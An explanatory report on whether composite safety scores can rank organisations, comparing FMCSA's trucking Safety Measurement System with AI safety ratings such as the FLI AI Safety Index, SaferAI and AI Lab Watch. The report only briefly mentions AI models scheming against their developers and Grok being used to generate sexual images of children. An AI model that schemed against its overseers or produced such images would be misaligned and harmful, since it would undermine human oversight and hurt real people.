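# Can composite safety scores reliably rank AI developers or models?

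## What a composite safety score is and what it would take to trust a ranking

A composite safety score combines several measurements of safety into one number or grade. Public agencies in the United States have long built such scores for hospitals, schools and trucking companies, and since 2024 several organisations have done the same for artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A to F. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages each language model's results on five tests of its behaviour. Readers tend to treat the results as a ranking. For example, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic had come first in the latest Index, Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

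Such a ranking is probably more reliable in some parts of the list than in others. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, where an A counts as 4 and an F as 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, while Z.ai, in fifth place, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, in sixth, scored 0.87. The Index averages the grades of seven reviewers, so a lower grade for Z.ai from one of them could have swapped the two.

American truck safety is a useful place to study the question because crashes can be counted, so anyone with the data can score companies on one period and check which ones crashed in the next. The US government has scored truck and bus companies (motor carriers, or carriers for short) since 1997. Since 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has used the Safety Measurement System (SMS), which turns roadside violations and past crashes into percentiles. According to the National Academies'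 *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), about 550,000 carriers were active, and roughly 200,000 of them had enough data for a score. Each year, inspectors carried out some 3.5 million roadside inspections, and large trucks and buses had about 100,000 crashes that killed or injured someone.

Official bodies have reviewed these scores repeatedly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scoring programme in 2011. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) then rebuilt the scoring for nearly 315,000 carriers from two years of records and compared the results with crashes over the next 18 months. FMCSA replied in 2015 that its parent department still had "significant concerns" about the analysis, and Congress then ordered the National Academies study. The auditor, the regulator and an outside expert panel have therefore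 all debated the same scores using much the same data. The AI Safety Index is much newer, having first appeared in November 2024.

### The terms

An *indicator* is a single measured or judged item that feeds a score. A *composite* combines several indicators using a formula, as a grade average combines a pupil's marks. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries, reserves composites for concepts too broad for any one indicator, such as competitiveness. It also describes a long-running dispute over their use. Supporters think a single overall score captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policy makers. Opponents would publish only the indicators because they consider the weights in the formula arbitrary. The handbook leaves the dispute unresolved and judges a composite by whether it is fit for its purpose.

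Trucking shows why people combine safety indicators. Crashes matter most, but they are too rare to reveal much about a single truck. The National Academies panel calculated that, at 2012 crash rates, a truck that covers 150,000 miles a year would go about 470 years between fatal crashes and 23 years between injury crashes. A truck twice as dangerous would still go 11.5 years between injury crashes. So FMCSA also counts violations of safety rules, which are far more common, and pools them. The panel thought pooling also made the result fairer, since a carrier needs several violations before it looks unsafe.

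Counts of violations or harms should be divided by *exposure*, the amount of activity in which they could have occurred. A waiter who breaks two glasses in a year is more careful than one who breaks two in a weekend. For a carrier, exposure is miles driven or inspections received. For an AI model, it might be the number of times people use it.

A *latent trait* is a quality that nobody can observe directly and that must be inferred from indicators. GAO compares this to the way psychologists infer depression from a questionnaire. The National Academies panel treated a carrier's safety culture as a latent trait. It assumed that a lax company should collect many kinds of violations, and that all of them should become rarer if its management improves. That assumption seems weaker for AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) denies outright that safety is a single concept.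 Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, point out that two models with the same total can differ sharply on a specific behaviour. For example, one might refuse every request for help with a weapon but leak personal data, while the other does the reverse.

*Reliability* is how consistent a score would be if someone repeated the measurement. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams every time for the same bag of flour is reliable, even if the bag weighs 600. When people assign the scores, they are part of the measurement. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter from the testing standards of the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and its partners, counts differences between qualified raters as a source of error.

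*Construct validity* is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has less of it, because the exam partly measures English. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts the outcome it is supposed to warn about. A driving test has it if the people who pass with few faults go on to have few accidents.

### Separating groups and ordering individuals

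A reliable score can still be invalid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same result every time and still leave out much of what it should cover. A numerical example with six imaginary courier firms illustrates this. Suppose that an observer knows each firm's true injury rate, but everyone else has only two scores: the share of the firm's paperwork that an inspector finds complete, and how often its drivers brake hard, where lower is better.

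| Firm | True injuries per million miles | Complete paperwork, visit 1 | Complete paperwork, visit 2 | Hard braking per 1,000 miles, month 1 | Hard braking per 1,000 miles, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 71% | 72% | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 94% | 94% | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 80% | 79% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 11 | 92% | 91% | 9 | 10 |
| E | 12 | 75% | 75% | 11 | 8 |
| F | 13 | 88% | 88% | 8 | 11 |

The paperwork score is very reliable. The firms rank B, D, F, C, E, A on both visits, and no firm's score changes by more than a point. But the ranking is unrelated to injuries, and firm A, which has the fewest, comes last. Perhaps the score mostly reflects how many clerks a firm employs.

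Hard braking does better. In both months A, B and C stay at four or below and D, E and F at eight or above, so the score correctly separates the three safe firms from the three dangerous ones. But it is nearly useless for ranking firms within each trio. B has the best score of all six firms in the first month and the worst of its trio in the second. The correlation between first-month braking and the true injury rate is 0.92 across the six firms, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but it is negative within each trio. Someone who saw only the 0.92 might well trust the whole ranking.

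Statisticians call this mistake an ecological fallacy, which means assuming that a pattern between groups also holds for the individuals in them. GAO raised this problem with earlier evaluations of the SMS, several of which had compared average crash rates for large groups of carriers. In GAO's data, the 7,201 carriers that the SMS method marked as high risk had a higher crash rate as a group than carriers in general, but only 39% of them crashed in the following 18 months. The group's crash rate is therefore a poor guide to any one member. The other 61% weren't necessarily safe, since a small, dangerous carrier can go years without a crash.

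AI model rankings show a similar pattern. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and scoring methods, then tested 13 open models on every combination. They excluded one scoring method from the rankings because it marked nearly every answer as unsafe. Google's Gemma-2 ranked among the three safest models in every remaining combination, and two models with their refusals removed always ranked among the four least safe. The order varied much more in the middle, where one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. A buyer choosing between two ordinary models would usually be comparing models in this middle group.

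### Four uses of a score

Whether any of this matters depends on how the score will be used. *Reliability and Validity* (Guilford Press, 2018), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a test whose makers equate extroversion with a loud voice. The test is valid by their definition, and it does no harm until an employer uses it to pick telemarketers. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity for a particular interpretation and use, so a score with several uses needs evidence for each. GAO likewise said that how precise the SMS has to be depends on its purpose. Four purposes are common, and they have different requirements.

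Screening, which means picking out companies for a closer look, is the least demanding use. FMCSA officials described the SMS to GAO as a "general radar screen". For screening, the flagged companies as a group must have clearly more safety problems than the rest, but their order hardly matters, because an investigator will visit and check. The hard-braking score would be good enough for this. False alarms still do harm when investigators are scarce, because each one takes a visit away from a worse company.

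Ranking all the companies requires much more. A ranking of *n* companies implies *n*(*n* − 1)/2 claims that one is safer than another, or 36 for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Claims about companies in adjacent places are the hardest to support, and they make headlines when a company moves up or down a place. When companies are scored relative to each other, noise in one company's measurements also affects the others' results. GAO noted that because FMCSA ranks carriers against each other, badly measured carriers push the percentiles of well-measured ones up or down.

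Certifying a company as safe requires an absolute standard, which a ranking doesn't supply. The best company in a poor field may still be unsafe. Anthropic came first in the July 2026 Index with a C+. A score used for certification needs precision only near the pass mark, but it needs a lot there because a company that passes might not be checked again. The truck regulator, FMCSA, worked under a stricter rule for this kind of decision than for its warning letters. At the time of GAO's audit, it could declare a carrier unfit only after an on-site inspection. FMCSA was planning to decide some cases using performance data, and GAO warned that limited data could misrepresent a carrier's safety.

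Tracking one company over time requires a fixed measure, which percentiles don't provide. The National Academies described complaints from carriers whose percentiles had worsened even though they had improved, because their peers had improved faster. The panel added that a relative measure does have the advantage of staying useful while the whole industry gets safer. Ranks in the AI Safety Index have the same weakness as percentiles. Meta and xAI both held a D in the winter 2025 edition. Meta then rose two places as its grade went from D to D+, while xAI fell three places as its grade went from D to F. The grades are better evidence of change than the ranks, provided that the reviewers applied the same standard both times.

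Publishers can't control which of these uses people make of a score. FMCSA warned readers in a disclaimer not to draw conclusions about a carrier's safety from its SMS scores. The Department of Defense still used the scores in its minimum criteria for carriers of hazardous munitions, which is close to certification.

### Where the comparison with trucking may fail

Lessons from trucking may not carry over to AI, for at least four reasons.

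- There are few AI developers. The SMS gives percentiles to about 200,000 carriers, and the AI Safety Index grades nine companies.
- AI products change fast. The SMS looks back over two years of a carrier's inspections and crashes, a period in which an AI company may replace its models several times.
- Some of the harms are rare and severe. Truck crashes happen every day, whereas the Index has a whole domain, existential safety, for catastrophes of which there are no past cases to count.
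- Graders take the place of inspectors. A roadside inspector checks a vehicle and its driver against written regulations. The Index's reviewers read a file of evidence on each company and choose their own weights, and in many model benchmarks another language model does the judging.

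## How the US government scores truck and bus companies

FMCSA can visit only a small share of the companies it regulates, so it uses scores to decide which ones to contact. The National Academies reported in 2017 that each year the agency sent about 20,000 warning letters, carried out about 15,000 investigations and suspended or revoked a carrier's right to operate about 800 times. The roughly 550,000 active carriers varied widely in size. Owner-operators, who typically drive a single truck, made up 44% of them, while the largest 5% of carriers ran 67% of the vehicles. About 30,000 carriers closed each year and a similar number opened.

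The SMS replaced an earlier system, SafeStat, which rated carriers in four areas: accidents, drivers, vehicles and safety management. FMCSA tested the SMS, adjusted it after complaints from carriers and police, and adopted it nationally in December 2010. The SMS has seven categories, which the agency calls BASICs (Behavior Analysis and Safety Improvement Categories). Six count violations and one counts crashes. The table follows FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), the official description of the calculation.

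| BASIC | Example | Exposure | Minimum data for a percentile | Intervention threshold for most carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | Speeding, texting | Vehicles, adjusted for mileage | 3 inspections with a violation | 65 |
| Crash Indicator | Crashes | Vehicles, adjusted for mileage | 2 crashes | 65 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | Driving more than 11 hours | Driver inspections | 3 inspections with a violation | 65 |
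| Vehicle Maintenance | Faulty brakes | Vehicle inspections | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | Possessing drugs | Driver inspections | 1 inspection with a violation | 80 |
| Hazardous Materials Compliance | Leaking containers | Vehicle inspections with hazardous loads | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 |
| Driver Fitness | No valid licence | Driver inspections | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 |

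FMCSA does not combine the seven percentiles into an overall score. Each BASIC is itself a composite, and the agency looks at how many of the percentiles are too high.

### From inspections to a percentile

Most of the data come from roadside inspections. An inspector, usually a state or local police officer, checks the driver, the vehicle or both against federal rules and records any violations, whether or not the driver gets a ticket. States also report every crash that kills someone, injures someone badly enough to need immediate treatment, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Carriers supply their own fleet size and annual mileage on a form they must update every two years.

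The SMS uses the last 24 months of inspections and crashes, with some exceptions. FMCSA removes a violation if the carrier shows that a court dismissed the citation. Since 2020, it has also left out crashes that its reviewers judge the carrier could not have prevented. If an inspector lists the same violation several times in one inspection, the SMS counts it once.

Each violation then gets a severity weight from 1 to 10. Texting while driving has a weight of 10, drifting out of lane has 5, and driving 6 to 10 miles per hour over the limit has 4. In four of the six violation categories, the weight rises by 2 if the inspector issues an "out-of-service" order, which keeps the driver or vehicle off the road until someone fixes the problem. The weights from one inspection can't total more than 30 in any one BASIC. A crash gets a weight of 1 for a tow-away or 2 for an injury or death, plus 1 if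 hazardous material escapes.

The severity weights are based on both statistics and judgement. According to FMCSA, experts first grouped similar violations so that rare ones could be analysed together with common ones. Analysts then used regression to estimate how strongly each group's violation rate was related to drivers' crash involvement, and enforcement staff adjusted the results to reflect how severe the resulting crashes would be. Finally, the analysts tested several sets of weights on old data to see how well each identified carriers with high crash rates over the following 18 months. Each BASIC has its own scale, so a 5 for bad driving doesn't represent the same risk as a 5 for bad maintenance, and FMCSA warns against adding weights from different BASICs.

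A time weight makes recent events matter more. FMCSA multiplies severity by 3 for anything in the last six months, by 2 for anything between six and 12 months old, and by 1 for anything older. The products add up to a total for each BASIC, and dividing the total by exposure gives what FMCSA calls the carrier's *measure*:

measure = sum of (severity weight × time weight) ÷ exposure

In most BASICs, exposure is the number of relevant inspections, each with a time weight of 3, 2 or 1. This works when inspectors discover the violation during the inspection, as they do with a worn tyre, because a clean inspection is then evidence of good maintenance. But speeding is often the reason the police stopped the truck, so FMCSA uses fleet size as the measure of exposure for Unsafe Driving and crashes. As a result, a clean inspection does not lower a carrier's Unsafe Driving measure.

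During the trial, FMCSA found that counting only vehicles flagged too many carriers that keep their trucks on the road all day, while counting only miles flagged too many whose trucks mostly stood idle. Its mileage data were also incomplete. Since August 2010, it has combined the two measures by multiplying a carrier's average number of vehicles by a "utilization factor". For fleets made up mainly of tractor-trailers or motor coaches, the factor is 1 up to 80,000 miles per vehicle a year, then rises steadily to 1.6 at 160,000. It returns to 1 above 200,000, presumably because FMCSA doubts such high figures, and is also 1 for carriers with no recent mileage on file.

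Within each BASIC, FMCSA ranks carriers only against others in the same "safety event group". It groups them by how many inspections, inspections with violations, or crashes they have had, because rates vary more when they come from little data. For Unsafe Driving and crashes, it also separates fleets of tractor-trailers and coaches from fleets of smaller trucks. Within each group, the carrier with the lowest measure gets a percentile of 0 and the one with the highest gets 100. A carrier at the 72nd percentile has therefore done worse than about 72% of its group, but that percentile is of little use for comparing it with a carrier in another group.

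Since July 2025, FMCSA has excluded carriers with an Unsafe Driving measure of 250 or more from the ranking because measures that high are likely to be errors. It gives these carriers a percentile of 100 instead.

A percentile at or above the intervention threshold produces an "alert", which may lead to a warning letter, an investigation or closer monitoring. The thresholds are lower for the BASICs that FMCSA found to have the strongest links to crashes, and for carriers whose crashes tend to do more harm. For example, the Unsafe Driving threshold is 50 for passenger carriers and 60 for carriers of hazardous materials. A carrier can also get an alert without a high percentile if an investigation in the past year found a very serious violation or a pattern of lesser ones. Since Congress changed the law in 2015, the public has been able to see percentiles and alerts only for passenger carriers.

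A further label, "high risk", applies to carriers that FMCSA (2012) said it prioritises for investigation because they have problems in multiple BASICs. Under the 2015 law, the agency must review any carrier that stays among the highest-risk ones for four months in a row.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company hauls freight with tractor-trailers. Eighteen months ago it had three trucks, six months ago it had four, and now it has five, so FMCSA uses an average of four. It reports 400,000 miles a year, or 100,000 per truck, which makes its utilization factor 1 + (100,000 − 80,000) ÷ 133,333 = 1.15. Its exposure for Unsafe Driving is 4 × 1.15 = 4.6.

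In the past two years, three inspections of its drivers have turned up an Unsafe Driving violation:

| When | Violation | Severity weight | Time weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months ago | Texting while driving | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 8 months ago | Speeding, 6–10 mph over the limit | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 months ago | Failing to stay in lane | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| | | | **Total** | **43** |

The company's measure is 43 ÷ 4.6 = 9.35. It has had three such inspections, so it is grouped with the tractor-trailer and coach fleets that have had three to eight. Its percentile depends on the other carriers in the group. If the group has 1,001 carriers and 720 of them have lower measures, the company is at the 72nd percentile, which is above the threshold of 65, and it gets an alert.

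This result depends heavily on a few facts. The single texting violation supplies 30 of the 43 points. If the company had let its mileage form lapse, its utilization factor would have dropped to 1 and its measure would have risen to 10.75, even if its drivers had driven exactly the same way. Just over three months from now, if inspectors record nothing new and the fleet stays the same size, the texting violation will be worth 20 points and the measure will fall to 7.17. About a month later, the lane violation will pass the 24-month limit. The company will then have only two inspections with violations, too few for an Unsafe Driving percentile.

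Vehicle Maintenance works differently because it measures exposure by inspections. Suppose the same company has had ten vehicle inspections: three in the last six months, three in the six months before that, and four earlier. Their time weights add up to 9 + 6 + 4 = 19. Five of the inspections found something wrong, the minimum needed for a percentile.

| When | Violation | Severity weight | Time weight | Points |
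|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months | Worn tyre, truck ordered off the road | 8 + 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Last 6 months | Brake lamps not working | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 6–12 months ago | Badly joined brake tubing | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Over 12 months ago | Brake lamps not working | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Over 12 months ago | Loose joint in the drive shaft | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | | | **Total** | **65** |

The measure is 65 ÷ 19 = 3.42. If 600 of 1,001 carriers in the group have lower measures, the company is at the 60th percentile, below the threshold of 80.

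If an inspector then checks one more truck and finds nothing wrong, the exposure rises to 22 and the measure improves to 2.95. But the company has now had 11 inspections, which moves it from the Vehicle Maintenance group for 5 to 10 inspections to the group for 11 to 20. FMCSA will rank it against a new set of carriers, and its percentile may get worse.

FMCSA's 2023 proposal to change the calculation, *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System*, gives an example of this. A carrier with ten inspections had a measure of 1.51 and a percentile of 53. After a clean eleventh inspection, its measure improved to 1.37 but its percentile rose to 75, high enough to trigger an alert in a BASIC with a threshold of 65.

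The likely cause is that FMCSA drops carriers with no violations before it ranks the rest. To be ranked, a carrier with five inspections must have violations in at least one in five, but a carrier with 20 inspections only in one in 20. Measures therefore tend to be higher in groups with fewer inspections, so a measure that is average in one group can look bad in the next group up.

### The revision that has yet to start

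FMCSA has decided on a substantial revision of the SMS that would fix this and other problems, but the revision does not appear to be in use as of late 2026. The agency proposed the changes in February 2023 and confirmed most of them in November 2024, in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). It left the launch date to a later notice, which it does not seem to have published. The Trucker, a trade publication, reported that at a January webinar on the changes, FMCSA would not commit to a date. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still described the overhaul as upcoming. The strongest evidence is that the methodology FMCSA reissued in June 2026 still has the ten-point severity weights and the safety event groups. Carriers can look up their results under the new method on a preview website, but FMCSA still uses the old method to decide who gets an alert.

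The revision starts with the list of violations. By 2023 the SMS used 959 violation codes, up from about 650 a decade earlier, mostly because inspectors were given more specific ways to describe the same faults. An inspector who finds a faulty brake, for example, might cite the brake itself, the tubing under the vehicle or the tubing where it connects to the tractor. Since the SMS counts each code once per inspection, a carrier's score depends partly on how many codes the inspector writes down. FMCSA proposed to merge the 959 codes, plus 14 that the SMS didn't yet use, into 116 groups. The 369 codes for hazardous materials would become 14 groups. The numbers have since changed to more than 2,000 codes and about 100 groups, according to a later FMCSA summary.

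The severity scale would shrink from ten points to two. A violation group would get a weight of 2 if it includes out-of-service violations or, in Unsafe Driving, offences for which a driver can lose their commercial licence. All other groups would get a weight of 1. FMCSA acknowledged that critics had called the old weights too subjective.

Several industry groups liked the idea of a simpler scale but thought this one went too far. The American Trucking Associations and others said it would make severe violations hard to tell from mild ones, and the Minnesota Trucking Association wanted a lower level for paperwork errors. FMCSA replied that recording a violation mattered more than customising its weight, because badly run carriers have violations of all kinds. Of the three simplified schemes it had tested, this one identified the carriers with the highest crash rate. If FMCSA is right, fine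 distinctions on the old scale, such as between a 4 and a 5, added very little.

"Proportionate percentiles" would replace the sharp boundaries between safety event groups. Instead of ranking a carrier within one group, FMCSA would blend the percentiles its measure would receive in neighbouring groups, giving more weight to the group whose typical member has a similar number of inspections. In the agency's example, the percentile of the carrier with the clean eleventh inspection would improve slightly, from 67.4 to 67.0, instead of worsening from 53 to 75.

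FMCSA would also update the groups' benchmarks only periodically. Between updates, a carrier's percentile would change only because of its own record, so carriers could use it to track their progress from month to month, which the current percentiles don't allow. Carriers would have to restart the comparison after each update.

FMCSA would also change the categories. It would move drug and alcohol violations, which are too rare to work well as a separate category, into Unsafe Driving. It would split Vehicle Maintenance in two, with one category for faults a driver could spot while driving or when checking the truck before or after a trip. FMCSA based these changes on a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding violations that tend to occur together.

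Carriers would no longer get a percentile in a category if they had no violations in it in the past 12 months. The utilization factor would cover vehicles that travel up to 250,000 miles a year. For most carriers, the thresholds in Driver Fitness and Hazardous Materials Compliance would rise from 80 to 90, because these two categories have the weakest links to crashes. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association asked whether FMCSA should use a category at all if a carrier has to be worse than 90% of its peers before anyone acts. The agency answered that the categories still help carriers find and correct their patterns of violations.

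FMCSA calculated that the changes together would flag 3% more carriers and that the flagged group would have a crash rate 10% higher than the group flagged now. These screening gains are modest and apply to the flagged carriers as a group. The agency had also tested and rejected a more radical replacement, an item response theory model that the National Academies had recommended.

FMCSA proposed renaming its scoring categories, the BASICs, "safety categories". The American Trucking Associations suggested "compliance categories" instead, and the American Bus Association agreed that this was more accurate. FMCSA maintained that every category is strongly related to safety, but it adopted the industry's term, saying it was simpler. The term is also more cautious, because most of the categories count broken rules, and how well broken rules predict crashes is a separate question.

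## How AI developers and models are scored for safety

Nonprofits, universities and individuals score AI companies using what the companies publish, what they disclose when asked, and what outsiders learn by testing the models. Unlike FMCSA, which can draw on millions of roadside inspections and order a carrier off the road, these scorers have no inspectors or enforcement power. Some rate developers, and others rate individual models. The AI Safety Index rates developers but uses several model benchmarks as evidence, so an error in a benchmark can affect a company's grade.

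### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. To choose the companies, the institute consulted the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, and looked for developers that had leading models and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek didn't have a model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

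That produced nine companies, which the institute assessed on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, watermarks, user privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy for managing severe risks |
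| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

Thirty-five of the indicators came from the previous edition. The two new ones cover how companies respond to serious incidents and how they govern military use of their models.

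For each indicator, the institute compiled the relevant facts about every company, usually as descriptions rather than numbers. For bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), the reviewers received a description of each company's programme or a note that the institute had found none. Nobody scored the indicators separately. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give a fact in the Index, whereas an SMS violation has a fixed number of points.

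The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Most of it came from public material such as model documentation, research papers, company policies, interviews and press reports. In April the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects they publish little about, including whistleblowing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. The institute can't check most of what companies say about themselves, and it assumes that their official reports are true.

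Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because they follow government standards instead. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules, along with the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It told reviewers to treat these as background and use their own judgement.

The seven reviewers are mostly academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each graded only the domains in their field, so a domain grade may come from fewer than seven people. They gave every company a letter from A to F, with optional pluses and minuses. The institute supplied a short description of each letter. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no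 credible assessment. Because these standards are absolute, all nine companies could in principle earn an A, or all nine could fail.

The institute then converted the letters to numbers on its four-point scale, adding 0.3 for a plus and subtracting 0.3 for a minus. If five reviewers graded a company's governance B, B−, C+, C+ and C, the domain score would be (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 5 = 2.46. The company's overall score is the mean of its six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten.

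| Company | Score | Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
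| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Readers can't exactly reproduce the overall scores from this table, because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55, for example, but its overall score is 2.66. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagreed. Its report gives OpenAI a C in the summary table but a C+ in the text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

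The largest gap in the list, 0.69 points, separates Google DeepMind from Meta. The top three companies have the three highest grades in every domain, so their lead over the rest doesn't depend on any one domain. The other six all got an F in Existential Safety, so that domain does little to separate them.

xAI's Grok 4.3 matched or beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the average score of all four benchmarks in the Current Harms file, yet Google got a C in that domain and xAI got an F. The reviewers' comments on xAI were about reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children and to "nudify" photographs of real people. The reviewers evidently gave harm to actual people more weight than benchmark results, which seems reasonable, but no published formula specifies how much more.

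Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against employees there.

According to the institute, the Index assesses how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI. The indicators for this broad concept cover results, such as a model's behaviour in tests, as well as procedures and promises. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could score badly on both and still be careful with its models.

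### Other ratings of developers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates companies only on their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They drew up 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept. For chemical and biological weapons, a company could express this as a number of deaths.

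Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that barely mentions the subject gets 10%, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may consider" it. The criteria fall under four headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within each heading and counted the four headings equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four headings, which gives an overall score of 34%.

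The other overall scores were:

- OpenAI 33%
- G42 24%
- Meta 21%
- Google DeepMind 20%
- Microsoft and Amazon 18%
- xAI and NVIDIA 16%
- Magic 11%
- Naver 10%
- Cohere 8%

A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51%, so a full score would require much more than current practice. The Emirati company G42 came third, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

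For each criterion, one researcher gave the first score and two others checked it for consistency. This tests reliability less well than having several people score the same framework independently. But SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for any score they disagree with. The AI Safety Index has more independent judges but gives readers far less access to their reasoning.

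Stelling and colleagues state that they measure written commitments. A company might do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The criteria also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company can get credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

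This narrow focus changes the order. Meta came one point ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework described possible catastrophes in more detail and committed the company more clearly to monitoring released models, while Google's wording left it more discretion. In the AI Safety Index, reviewers graded the same kind of document using SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, but they gave Google a C and Meta a C−. Both differences are tiny, and the companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments. SaferAI's 2025 scores are also dated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they assess, and according to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI most recently updated its ratings in July 2026.

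Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the latest edition, groups the indicators by stage of production. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and water. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover how people access and use it.

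The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. It compiled information on six more, partly using an AI agent whose findings it checked by hand, and scored all 13. It then discussed the scores with the companies, which could clarify or add to their disclosures. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The mean was 41. Anthropic's disclosures earned points on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI scored, and on others that OpenAI missed.

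The mean had been 58 the year before, but the drop is hard to interpret because the team had rewritten the indicators and made several stricter. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into taking part. Transparency helps outsiders judge safety, but a company could in principle earn many points by describing a dangerous model in detail.

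Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch by himself. He listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scored seven companies on them. He weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how informative it is, so important criteria that outsiders can hardly observe get less weight. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its models from theft by the most capable attackers, or above 8% for preparing for models that scheme against their developers. The best score for publishing and supporting safety research was 70%.

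Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and wrote that he stood by the words more than the numbers. When he launched the current version, he similarly said he saw it mostly as a collection of information (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). One reader asked why, in that case, the site showed so many numbers, and he answered that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. Another asked what a score of 37% would mean, a fair question for any of these ratings. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

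### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A model benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts. Its makers write the prompts, send them to a model and record the answers. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks each answer. Averaging the marks gives the model's score on that benchmark, and averaging the scores from several benchmarks gives the composite score.

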